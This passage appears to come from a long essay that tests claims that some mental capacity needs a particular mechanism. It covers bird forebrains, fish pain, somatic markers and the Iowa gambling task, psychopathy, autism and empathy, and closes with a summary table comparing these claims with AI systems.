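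Searle's reason was that a simulation is not the real thing. A simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and a simulation of photosynthesis doesn't produce sugar. But a computer that simulates someone doing addition does produce the sum. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like sugar or more like addition, and the Chinese Room argument assumes an answer. The mistakes that models make or avoid will not settle this question, but it can still matter, for instance to whether a machine that writes "I promise" has made a promise.

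## Higher cognition and the cortex

The claim was that complex thought requires a neocortex, the sheet of tissue that covers most of a mammal's brain, and that birds, which lack one, therefore act mostly on instinct. Engineers built the systems that tested the claims about chess, grammar and planning, but in this case an alternative to the neocortex had evolved in birds.

Most of the neocortex has six layers of neurons. In a simplified account, signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and arrive mainly in layer 4. Neurons there pass them to layers 2 and 3, which combine them with other information, and layers 5 and 6 send the results elsewhere. Roughly the same circuit repeats in columns across the whole neocortex.

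A bird's forebrain consists largely of clusters of neurons. The German anatomist Ludwig Edinger, a founder of comparative neuroanatomy around 1900, ranked brains from "lower" to "higher" animals. He and his followers took the clusters for an enlarged striatum, a structure beneath the cortex in mammals, and associated it with instinct. They gave its parts names such as "archistriatum". Neuroanatomists adopted new names only in 2002, according to *Birds may represent a useful animal model for studying human mental disorders*.

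*The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* recounts that scientists once thought birds incapable of the finer mental skills of mammals because birds lack a layered neocortex. Edinger also got the anatomy wrong by classing most of a bird's forebrain as striatum. It is mostly pallium, the same upper part of the forebrain that becomes the cortex in mammals. But birds do lack a six-layered neocortex, so they can still show whether complex cognition needs one.

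### What jays, parrots and crows can do

In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues tested whether western scrub-jays, which store food and retrieve it later, provide for the next morning. Eight jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments and got breakfast in only one. After three mornings in each, the researchers gave them pine nuts in the evening and, for the first time, let them store food in both places. The jays put about three times as many nuts in the compartment without breakfast. In a second experiment both compartments provided breakfast, peanuts in one and dog food in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the place that didn't serve it, which a habit of storing food wherever they had been hungry would not explain.

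Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex to answer questions in English. In a 1994 study she showed him mixed collections, such as red and blue keys and red and blue toy cars, and asked how many blue keys there were. Alex had to use both colour and kind to pick out the right objects. He gave the right number 83% of the time.

*Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes the third experiment, which measured self-control. In it, Can Kabadayi and colleagues let ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows learn to take food out of an opaque tube through its open ends. They then swapped in a transparent tube, so the birds had to resist going straight for the visible food and hitting the wall. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times larger, and jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times larger.

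Each of these results has limits. Alex was a single bird with years of training. Chappell warns that the tube task measures only one part of cognition, and that experience with transparent objects may help. Four of the other bird species in the comparison improved during the task, though none of the three crow species did. Still, instinct doesn't easily explain how a parrot counts blue keys, or how jays responded to an arrangement that the researchers had invented.

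Among the birds, species with larger brains did better on the tube task, but brain size could not explain why ravens matched chimpanzees. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues offered a likely reason in 2016, when they counted the neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows. Chappell reports that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and more of the neurons are in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses these data to compare the number of neurons in the pallium with the number in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. For every 100 neurons in the cerebellum, parrots have about 160 in the pallium, songbirds 98 and mammals 26. These counts suggest that the number of forebrain neurons matters more than their arrangement in layers, although they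 don't prove that having more of these neurons causes the birds' abilities.

### Crow neurons and the crow's answer

In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to trace the direction of nerve fibres in bird brains, and found layers and columns in the areas of the pallium that process sight and sound. This complicates the comparison, because part of the bird forebrain does resemble a cortex. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) suggest in *Conscious birds* that this is because the eye delivers a flat map of the scene, and a brain that analyses each point in several ways, for edges, brightness and colour, is likely to end up with a stack of flat sheets.

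But they found no such layers in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a cluster that does much the same job in birds as the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory in mammals. If higher cognition needed layers, birds should have them in the NCL.

Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert recorded from the NCL of two carrion crows for *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020). Güntürkün (2021) describes the design in *The conscious crow*. The crows watched a screen on which a grey square appeared in half of the trials, sometimes so faintly that they noticed it only about half the time. After a 2.5-second delay, a coloured cue appeared. If there had been a square, the crow had to respond to red and ignore blue. If there had been none, it had to do the reverse. During the delay, the crow had to remember whether it had seen a square, but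 it couldn't yet know whether to move.

Of 488 neurons, 262 responded selectively during the task. Some fired when the square appeared, and fired more for brighter squares. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity matched the crow's answer rather than what had been on the screen. They were active even when the crow reported a square that had not been there. Because the crow could not yet prepare a movement, this activity looks like a record of its decision about what it had seen.

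Nieder and colleagues went further and called the activity a marker of consciousness, since similar activity accompanies conscious sight in people. They concluded that conscious perception does not necessarily need a cerebral cortex. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects that the crows only made a decision about a stimulus. An animal could do that without any experience, and the recordings would look the same. He is right that the experiment does not rule this out. The experiment is much stronger evidence about cognition, because it shows a brain area without layers holding an abstract judgement until the animal learns what to do with it.

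### How the circuits develop

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. If it already had the circuits that both groups now use, birds have a rearranged version of those circuits rather than an independent alternative. The idea is plausible because sensory areas in both groups contain a similar chain of three kinds of neuron. One receives signals from the thalamus, a second integrates them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium.

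Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, published in *Science* in 2025, investigated whether the chain has a single origin. They injected chick and gecko embryos with a substance that cells absorb as they copy their DNA. It stays in neurons that form around that time, so the researchers could later see where those neurons ended up. They compared the results with what is known about mice:

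- In the mouse neocortex, the output neurons of the chain form first and many of the integrators form last.
- In the chick's main visual circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first. This circuit also grows from a different region of the embryonic pallium.
- Chicks have a second circuit, which grows from the same region as the mouse neocortex. There, neurons for all three jobs form over the same period.
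- Geckos have one circuit that develops in roughly the mouse's order and another that develops like the chick's visual circuit.

The researchers then pooled young chick and mouse neurons and grouped them by which genes were active. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons and form the chain, each came almost entirely from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which restrain other neurons, did. Birds and mammals thus seem to have inherited much the same inhibitory neurons but evolved different chains around them.

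This conclusion assumes, as Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge, that circuits with a common origin should still develop in a similar way. Some biologists think instead that development can change while the finished circuit stays the same. The gecko evidence also comes from only two or three embryos at each stage. The researchers consider separate evolution more likely, but say that their methods cannot rule out a common origin.

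The companion studies in *Science* mostly support the same conclusion. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues catalogued almost 92,000 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons had clear counterparts in mice, but most excitatory neurons outside the hippocampus, a region important for memory, did not. In the main sensory areas, the chicken neurons that receive signals from the thalamus resembled mouse neurons that process smell, rather than the layer 4 neurons of the neocortex that anatomists had long expected them to match.

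Zaremba and colleagues also found that two regions of the chicken forebrain start out with mostly different cells and end up sharing many cell types. Similar adult neurons can therefore have different origins, so a resemblance between a bird's neurons and a mammal's is weak evidence of common descent. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker and colleagues used neural networks to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in birds and mammals. They found that neurons in one part of the bird pallium, the mesopallium, most resembled those in the deep layers of the neocortex.

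### What both kinds of brain have

Bird and mammal forebrains are more alike in their wiring than in their layout. Güntürkün describes a network in the bird forebrain in which a few densely connected hubs link many specialised areas, as in mammals. The NCL is the largest hub, and the prefrontal cortex has a similar position in the mammalian network. Researchers mapped the bird network in pigeons, so having it cannot be what sets crows apart from other birds.

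*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that may be necessary for complex cognition in birds and that evolved separately in mammals:

- a large number of neurons in the parts of the pallium that combine information
- an area that works like the prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger, to those parts
- changing patterns of activity that support working memory

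The review calls these features "hard-to-replace", which is more careful than calling them necessary. If they evolved twice, that is some evidence that few other designs work as well. But both lineages began with the same ancestral forebrain, including a thalamus and many of the same inhibitory neurons. They may have evolved similar wiring because it was the easiest to reach from there, and other designs might work equally well. If both lineages inherited the wiring, the similarity is even weaker evidence that it is necessary.

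The old doctrine that flexible problem solving requires a layered neocortex was wrong. This is a case of multiple realizability at the level of anatomy, but perhaps not at the level of circuits, which may work in much the same way in birds and mammals. A looser claim, that complex cognition requires hubs and a large number of neurons to combine information, fits both groups and may be true of animals. Two groups of related animals are too few to establish it for every possible mind.

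### Whether fish feel pain

Nobody can test a similar claim about pain with a puzzle. In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), the neuroscientist Brian Key identified the part of the human brain that he considers directly responsible for feeling pain, listed its main structural features and looked for them in fish. Since fish lack the necessary cell arrangement, local circuits and connections, he concluded that they cannot feel pain. In *Pain in fish* (2016), Rose points out that he himself had been drawing the same conclusion since 2002.

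Most of the published replies to Key were hostile. Brown (2016), in *Fish pain*, counted 34 commentaries by that point and accused Key of forcing a human template on all other vertebrates. Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, compared pain to vision. Many animals see well with eyes and nervous systems completely unlike ours, so a human mechanism for pain need not be the only one. This is a good objection to inferring from how people feel pain that nothing can feel it any other way. But the comparison is imperfect, because the dispute is over whether behaviour can show that an animal feels pain, as it can show that an animal sees.

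Some fish behaviour suggests that fish feel pain. In experiments published in 2003, Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected weak acid into the lips of rainbow trout. These trout took about three hours to start feeding again, compared with about 80 minutes for trout injected with salt water. Some rubbed their lips on the gravel. The acid-injected trout also paid little attention to an unfamiliar Lego tower that other trout avoided. Key proposed that a loss of normal behaviour would be good evidence of pain, and critics replied that this evidence already existed.

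Key (2016), in *Going beyond just-so stories*, answered that people mistake escape from harmful stimuli for consciousness. The two are distinct, since a person with a severed spinal cord may pull a foot away from a pinprick without feeling it. But such a reflex does not easily explain why a trout neglects food for hours. A robot could also imitate an injured trout. Sneddon, Wolfenden and colleagues, in *Ample evidence for fish sentience and pain*, reject comparisons with AI, arguing that it only mimics responses that people have observed and programmed. Nobody designed trout to look hurt, so their behaviour is better evidence of pain than the robot's would be.

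Bird brains weaken Key's argument but don't refute it. They show that a brain can solve problems without the layers that mammals use, but this evidence doesn't address pain. Key could also drop the requirement for layers and require only similar circuits. Fish might still not meet that requirement. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues note that researchers once proposed a three-neuron chain in the fish pallium, but later work failed to confirm it. But nobody has shown that such a chain produces the feeling of pain.

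Key later wrote, correctly, that science does not go by popular opinion, but opinion has continued to move away from him. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024 says there is strong scientific evidence of conscious experience in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates, including fish. Gutfreund thinks that science cannot answer the question for any animal. If he is right, this counts against Key as much as his critics, because people can report whether they are in pain and fish cannot, so nobody could check whether findings about the human cortex apply to fish. Whether pain requires a cortex remains undecided, and further experiments will not settle it until the two sides agree on what would count as evidence of feeling.

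## Judgement, morality and feeling

Researchers also disagree about what human feelings are good for. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in the 1990s that people need emotion to make sound decisions. Many philosophers and psychologists have argued that people need empathy to behave morally. The evidence for both claims comes mostly from people who seem to lack the feeling in question, so extending it to every possible mind takes a further argument.

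### The man who could not choose a restaurant

Elliot, whom the early papers call EVR, was a 35-year-old accountant when surgery for a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced after a long marriage, and eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he did at least as well as other people on nearly every standard test of intelligence, language and attention.

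Elliot could also reason about other people's problems. Linquist and Bartol's *Two Myths About Somatic Markers* describes a dilemma in which a castaway has killed his companion for food, and a psychiatrist later refuses to treat him for nightmares. Elliot answered without hesitation that the psychiatrist was wrong, because his duty was to treat patients, not judge them. But deciding where to have dinner could take Elliot hours. He would compare seating plans, menus and managers, drive to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still not be able to choose.

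Damasio noticed that patients like Elliot also showed and felt little emotion, and he suspected that this was the cause of their trouble. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Someone has a bad experience, such as losing money to a charming business partner, and feels it in the body, perhaps as a tightening of the stomach.
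2. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. When a similar offer comes along, the link revives the state. This can happen in the body itself or only in the brain's map of the body, which Damasio calls the "as if" loop.
4. The revived state, or somatic marker, counts against the offer. The person may notice it as a gut feeling or may be influenced without noticing.

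Damasio thought that markers quickly rule out some options, so that ordinary reasoning can deal with the rest. Without them, all the options would look about equally good and a person would have to work through every one. This would explain why his patient took so long to choose a restaurant. Feeling would then play much the same role as "zeroing in" on part of a chessboard does in Dreyfus's account.

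### Four decks of cards

Since the usual tests had not detected Elliot's problem, Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others at the University of Iowa devised a game that did. In the Iowa gambling task, a player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a loss. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ or when the game will end. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card, and Bechara (2003), in *Risky Business*, gives the totals:

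| Deck | Each card pays | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 on the ninth card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50 on each of five cards | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 on one card | +$250 |

Most healthy players gradually move to decks C and D, but patients with ventromedial damage keep returning to A and B.

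The best-known result came from a version with ten healthy players and six patients. The researchers measured how well each player's skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweating and so indicates arousal. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what the player knew about it. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reported that healthy players began to choose well before they could say which decks were good. They also began to sweat more when about to take a card from a risky deck, before they knew it was risky. The patients sweated when they won or lost, but never before choosing a card. Half of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those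 biases.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. The original questions were broad, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and people may not mention a hunch they are still unsure of. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play the game with those questions and 20 with more specific ones. The second group had to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would pick if they had to stick with one.

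Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice, judging each one by the results the player had seen so far. Early in the game, decks A and B are the best, because someone who has taken eight cards from deck B is $800 ahead and has no reason to switch. From the first set of questions, after 20 cards, most players could identify one of the two decks that had done best for them. They named a good deck more reliably than they chose one. The two groups played about equally well, so the extra questions had probably not taught the second group much.

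This removes the main reason for thinking that unconscious signals came first. As Maia and McClelland say, it doesn't prove that there were no such signals, since someone who can report a fact when asked may not have been using it. But later studies also give reason to doubt that the signals came first. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, tracked players' knowledge and sweating together and found that players improved after they gained knowledge of the decks, not after their skin began to respond differently to good and bad ones. In *Performance Under Stress*, an eye-tracking study, players who were not under stress knew enough to choose well after the first block of cards.

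The sweating seems to have reflected how much was at stake, and may not have been a warning. In the original game, the bad decks also have the biggest wins and losses. When another group of researchers gave the good decks the bigger swings, players sweated more before choosing from those decks, but still chose them. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and success, so differences in sweating would account for about 5% of the differences in performance. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller still, and journals' preference for positive results had probably inflated it.

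Maia and McClelland had another explanation for the patients' choices. Deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its first loss, so the patients' problem may be giving up a habit that used to pay. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards so the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players.

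In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues in the Iowa group replied that the hypothesis covered both conscious and unconscious emotional signals, so it didn't matter how early players knew which decks were bad. They added that giving up an old habit takes a signal to stop, which would itself be a somatic marker. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, in *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006), see the first reply as a retreat, because the group had earlier stressed unconscious signals. They are right, and the second reply makes it hard to think of a result that would count against the hypothesis. But Bechara and colleagues make one strong point, that some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, so something other than knowledge was missing. Maia and McClelland agree that nobody had fully explained what it was.

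If the missing element is a signal from the body, people who get fewer such signals should also play badly. Dunn and colleagues report that people with spinal cords severed at the neck played normally. Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control sweating and heart rate, did better than healthy players. Defenders of the theory can answer that hormones and facial muscles still send signals, or that the "as if" loop takes over. Either may be true, but allowing so many alternative routes makes the theory very difficult to test.

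The hypothesis still has supporters. Of two reviews from 2025, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* presents it as one of the explanations of how people learn the game, while *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes it as a weakened revival of a nineteenth-century theory that the evidence had already refuted. The two reviews may not be discussing the same claim. Linquist and Bartol count 38 versions of the hypothesis, which differ in whether markers are necessary or only helpful, whether they make decisions faster or more accurate, and which stage of a decision they affect. Linquist and Bartol think Elliot's reasoning was largely intact, but that he had trouble noticing when he needed to make a decision or acting on one he had made. Elliot's answer about the psychiatrist fits their interpretation better than Damasio's.

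Human decisions probably depend on emotion in some way, since the two often fail together. But a single injury can disrupt two abilities that don't depend on each other, just as a flat battery disables a car's horn and keeps its engine from starting. Less emotion can also improve decisions. In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues gave people $20 and offered them 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss, which returned $2.50 if they won and nothing if they lost. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to take them all. Healthy players took 58% of the bets and became more cautious after losing. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion took 84% and ended up with more money.

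### What a busy agent needs

Even if human decisions depend on emotion, it doesn't follow that every good decision-maker needs it. A better argument for the general claim is older than Damasio's and starts from the problem a decision-maker faces rather than from the human brain. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time, whereas people have many motives at once. Herbert Simon answered him in 1967. Simon agreed that an agent with many goals and limited attention in a changing world needs more than the ability to reason. It has to stop working on a problem when it has a good enough answer or has run out of time. It also needs something that can interrupt it, as when a person absorbed in a book notices smoke. Simon thought that emotion does this in people.

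Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981) that a robot with many motives and little time would need ways to rank its motives, react before it had finished thinking, and keep returning to urgent matters. They argued that these mechanisms would sometimes produce states like human emotions, even if nobody added emotions to the design. In such a state, a concern would keep interrupting the robot's thoughts even when it was trying to attend to something else. Sloman later criticised Damasio for inferring from cases of brain damage that intelligence requires emotion.

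Unlike the usual appeal to how people do things, this argument gives a reason that applies to designs nobody has thought of yet, although it is much less exact than a proof. But it shows only that something has to do what emotion does, and ordinary engineering can do much of that. When the computer on Apollo 11's lunar lander became overloaded during the descent in 1969, it dropped its less important jobs and kept steering, and it didn't need fear to do so. AlphaGo's networks, which steer its search towards promising moves, play a role close to the one Damasio gave somatic markers, without a body or a map of one.

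The claim that any good decision-maker needs emotion has therefore failed if emotion means feelings or signals from the body. It has held up in a more abstract form, which says that an agent with many goals and little time needs quick evaluations and a way to be interrupted. This version still rules out some designs, such as a program that works through every option for one goal before it looks at the next.

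### Psychopathy and moral rules

Elliot's doctors called his condition "acquired sociopathy" because he had become irresponsible and emotionally flat without losing his intelligence. People with psychopathy have such traits from early in life and often harm others without remorse. Many researchers have seen psychopathy as a natural experiment in what happens to morality without empathy.

James Blair gave the most detailed account of this kind in 1995. He noted that many animals stop attacking when a rival shows submission, and proposed that people have a similar mechanism, which makes signs of distress such as crying unpleasant to see and inclines them to stop what they are doing. In his account, a child who hits others and sees them cry comes to find the idea of hitting unpleasant. In a person with psychopathy the mechanism fails, so the idea of harming others never becomes unpleasant.

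Blair tested the idea with a task that most children can do by the age of four. They say that it would be all right to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Psychologists call this the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths largely failed to make the distinction. Blair had predicted that they would treat hitting like talking in class, as wrong only because of a rule. Instead they said that both would be wrong even without a rule. He suggested that they were trying to show how well they had learned the rules.

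If so, the task had measured their wish to make a good impression. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked which ones. This kept the prisoners from making a good impression by calling every act wrong. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although intelligence and some components of the score did. The original finding had mostly disappeared with a larger sample and a better test.

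Psychopaths apparently know a good deal about right and wrong. Maaike Cima and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2010, in a paper titled "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care". They resemble the card players who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. The claim about empathy then becomes a claim about moral conduct rather than moral knowledge. The evidence for that is better, since people with high psychopathy scores commit more violence.

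Psychopathy is a poor test of what a lack of empathy does on its own. Psychopaths also tend to be impulsive and fearless, to plan badly, and to have shallow emotions of every kind, and any of these traits might contribute to the harm they do. They may not even lack the ability to empathise. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy as they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Areas that normally respond to other people's feelings were less active in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference went away.

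Two cases that Damasio's group described in 1999 suggest that people may need certain feelings to acquire moral knowledge but not to keep it. Both patients had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. As adults they lied and stole, neglected their own children and showed no remorse, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas at the level of young children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Elliot, who was injured at 35, still reasoned well about such dilemmas. So few cases can't establish much, and the early damage may have impaired other kinds of learning.

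### Autism and respect for reasons

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett challenged the argument from psychopathy in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) by pointing to autistic people, many of whom have great difficulty imagining what others think and feel. If empathy were the source of morality, as followers of David Hume hold, these people should resemble psychopaths. Yet many are conscientious and care a great deal about fairness and doing the right thing. Kennett relied largely on published accounts of individuals, including the livestock scientist Temple Grandin. Some described working out by explicit reasoning how to treat other people, because they could not do it by intuition.

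Kennett concluded that these people act morally because they recognise that other people's interests give them reasons to act, just as their own do. This is closer to Immanuel Kant's view of morality than to Hume's. She thought psychopaths don't give enough weight to reasons, which would also explain why they so often neglect their own long-term interests.

Her argument holds only if autistic people lack the kind of empathy that matters for morality, and the evidence suggests that most have it. Empathy can mean working out what someone feels or being affected by it. Blair found in the 1990s that autistic children could tell moral from conventional rules even when they failed tests of understanding other people's beliefs. They also showed skin responses to pictures of people in distress. In 2010 Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and colleagues compared boys with autism and boys with psychopathic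 tendencies. The autistic boys had trouble working out what others thought but cared about hurting people about as much as other boys did. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others thought but cared less about hurting them. So autistic people may behave well partly because they mind when they realise that others are suffering.

Victoria McGeer raised a different objection. The autistic people Kennett described seemed to her to have strong feelings about morality, including a passion for order and for everyone keeping to the rules. If that passion moves them, their conduct is not an example of reason working without emotion. Kennett could fairly reply that respect for reasons may well involve some feeling, and that she was arguing only against the need for empathy. But she would then have to give up the most striking conclusion readers might draw from her paper, that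 reason can produce moral conduct without emotion.

An important part of Kennett's argument survives. People can behave morally without a quick, intuitive grasp of what others feel, and explicit reasoning can partly substitute for it. Autism varies too much for a few articulate adults to represent it, but one clear exception is enough to refute a claim of necessity.

### Empathy and its rivals

Jesse Prinz agrees that morality depends on emotion but denies that it depends on empathy. In two papers from 2011 he argued that people condemn many things without sharing a victim's feelings. Tax evasion has no particular victim to feel for, and someone can resent a wrong done to himself without empathising with anyone. Prinz holds that moral judgements come from emotions such as anger, guilt and disgust, and that anger often moves people to act when empathy does not. He answers the argument from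 psychopathy by saying that psychopaths have weak emotions in general, so their behaviour is not evidence that empathy has a special role.

The psychologist Paul Bloom went further in *Against Empathy* (2016), arguing that feeling what others feel often makes people behave worse. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person at a time, usually someone nearby or similar, and neglects everyone else. He cites a 1995 experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. Participants could move her ahead of children who might need the treatment more. About three quarters of those who had tried to imagine her feelings did so, compared with about a third of those who had tried to stay objective.

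Bloom's alternative is rational compassion, which means caring about people's welfare without sharing their feelings and then reasoning about how to help. Critics can fairly object that compassion also favours people who are close at hand. They can add that Bloom's argument depends partly on a narrow definition of empathy, since many people would call his compassion a form of empathy. But the distinction matters for the claim that caring about others requires sharing their feelings. For example, a doctor who wanted patients to get better without feeling their pain might help them more than one who felt it.

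The claim that moral conduct requires empathy has failed, whether empathy is taken in Bloom's sense or as the skill of reading other people's minds. The evidence better fits a looser claim, that someone who reliably treats others well must give their interests some weight, even when nobody is watching and there is nothing to gain. That requirement excludes the psychopath who knows the rules but doesn't care about them, and Kennett, Prinz and Bloom could all accept it.

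They would disagree about whether that weight has to come from feeling. The question is undecided for people, because nobody has found a group who lack every kind of concern for others and still behave well. Autistic people are not such a group, and psychopaths lack too many other things to show what the absence of concern does by itself. Both groups also have human temptations to resist, so neither can show what an agent without those temptations would need. Some philosophers would add that, by definition, an agent that behaved perfectly without caring about anyone would be well behaved but not moral.

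## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the eight arguments, taken as a claim about what a system could do, has held exactly as its supporters first stated it, but looser versions of seven have held.

| Case | Said to be necessary | Built or found | Did the mechanism appear anyway? | Still done worse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Intuition beyond digital computers, or general intelligence | Deep Blue's search; AlphaGo's networks and search | In Go, as learned judgement of positions | Rare traps that amateurs can exploit | Failed; in Go, held in a more abstract form |
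| Vision | Models of solid parts, movement, or cortex-like wiring | Networks trained on photographs | Partly, as learned layers of features | Counting, tracing lines, altered images | Failed for naming objects; layers of learned features held; dependable perception undecided |
| Grammar | Innate grammar | Language models | Partly, as structure learned from text | Learning from a child's share of words | Failed; the need for some bias held; how children learn is undecided |
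| Structured thought | Built-in symbols | Trained transformers | Approximately, and learned | Combinations unlike those in training | Failed; symbol-like properties held; exact symbols undecided |
| Planning | An outside checker, a search procedure or an explicit world model | Reasoning models | Search did, in written working | Long outputs that nothing corrects | Failed; the need for some search held |
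| Understanding | Senses, a body or the causal powers of a brain | Models trained mostly on text | No | Applying concepts they can define | Failed where tested; the rest is undecided or definitional |
| Higher cognition | A layered neocortex | Crows, parrots and jays | Similar wiring did, without the layers | No clear cost | Failed; hubs and many neurons may be needed; pain undecided |
| Judgement and morality | Bodily emotion; empathy | Brain-injured and autistic people; ordinary programs | Quick evaluation and interruption did | Everyday decisions, in some patients | Failed; held in a more abstract form; whether concern needs feeling is undecided |

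### Why built-in mechanisms did worst

The worst record belongs to claims that a capacity needs a particular mechanism and that designers or genes must supply it, such as innate grammar or built-in symbols. These claims are risky because they have several parts, all of which must be right. One example is the claim that thought needs structure, that the structure must consist of exact symbols, and that somebody must build the symbols in. If each of these three parts independently had an even chance of being right, the whole claim would have a one in eight chance.

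The state of computing also misled people. When a computer could do only what a programmer had written out, saying that a machine needed a certain mechanism seemed the same as saying that somebody had to build it in. But a machine can also acquire a mechanism through training. Language models developed symbol-like states this way, and a chess network developed look-ahead, because these helped with the task.

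Less specific requirements held up better, probably because many of them follow from the task itself rather than from how people do it. A Go program has to judge unfinished positions somehow, because the game allows far too many continuations to follow them all to the end, and someone could work that out without watching a person play. By contrast, nothing about the task of recognising a cup requires a program to represent it with cylinders.

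Some of this success was easy to achieve, because weak claims are easier to satisfy than strong ones and hindsight shaped the wording of most of the looser versions in the table. Still, most of these versions exclude systems that people built and that did badly, such as Go programs that relied on search alone and language programs that counted short word sequences. A few necessity claims also have proofs, such as the theorems about perceptrons and world models.

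In most of the AI cases, machines gained the capacity well before they could match people's efficiency or reliability. Language models learned grammar from thousands of times more words than a child hears, and Go programs that beat champions still fell for a trick that an amateur could learn. So the human mechanism may matter less for making a capacity possible than for making it efficient or reliable. Training also usually optimizes for average success on examples like those in the training set. Birds differ from the AI cases in efficiency, since parrots and songbirds pack their neurons more densely than primates do. Flying animals presumably benefit a lot from a light brain, whereas AI companies have been able to buy more data and chips.

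When a claim that a mental capacity can only be built one way fails, its defenders can still argue that no other way is as efficient. This second claim is reasonable and often testable, but it is much weaker than the original and can become false as methods improve.

Other claims lasted because nobody agreed on how to test them. A chess game has a winner, and a block-stacking program either reaches its goal or doesn't, but the two sides in the disputes over machine understanding and fish pain do not agree on what result would settle the question. A better program could not have refuted Searle's argument, for example. The fact that such a claim has lasted is therefore not evidence that it is true.

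### Why hard tasks might force similar solutions

There is still good reason to expect capable systems to have something in common. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call it the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller the set of systems that can do it. They count task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. For example, many different networks could tell a square from a circle on a plain grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into a thousand categories. When few designs can do a task, two that can are more likely to be alike.

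Cao and Yamins themselves call the principle a tautology. It guarantees that the set of solutions shrinks, but not that the remaining solutions work in the same way. A device with two on/off inputs and one output shows the difference. There are four combinations of inputs, and so 16 possible rules for the output. Each time the task fixes the correct output for one combination, half of the remaining rules drop out:

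16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

Suppose that the last rule left is XOR ("exactly one"), so the task has fixed the device's behaviour completely. A network can still get every answer right in more than one way. It can subtract "both" from "at least one", as the two-layer solution to the perceptron's problem did, or it can detect "only the first" and "only the second" and add them.

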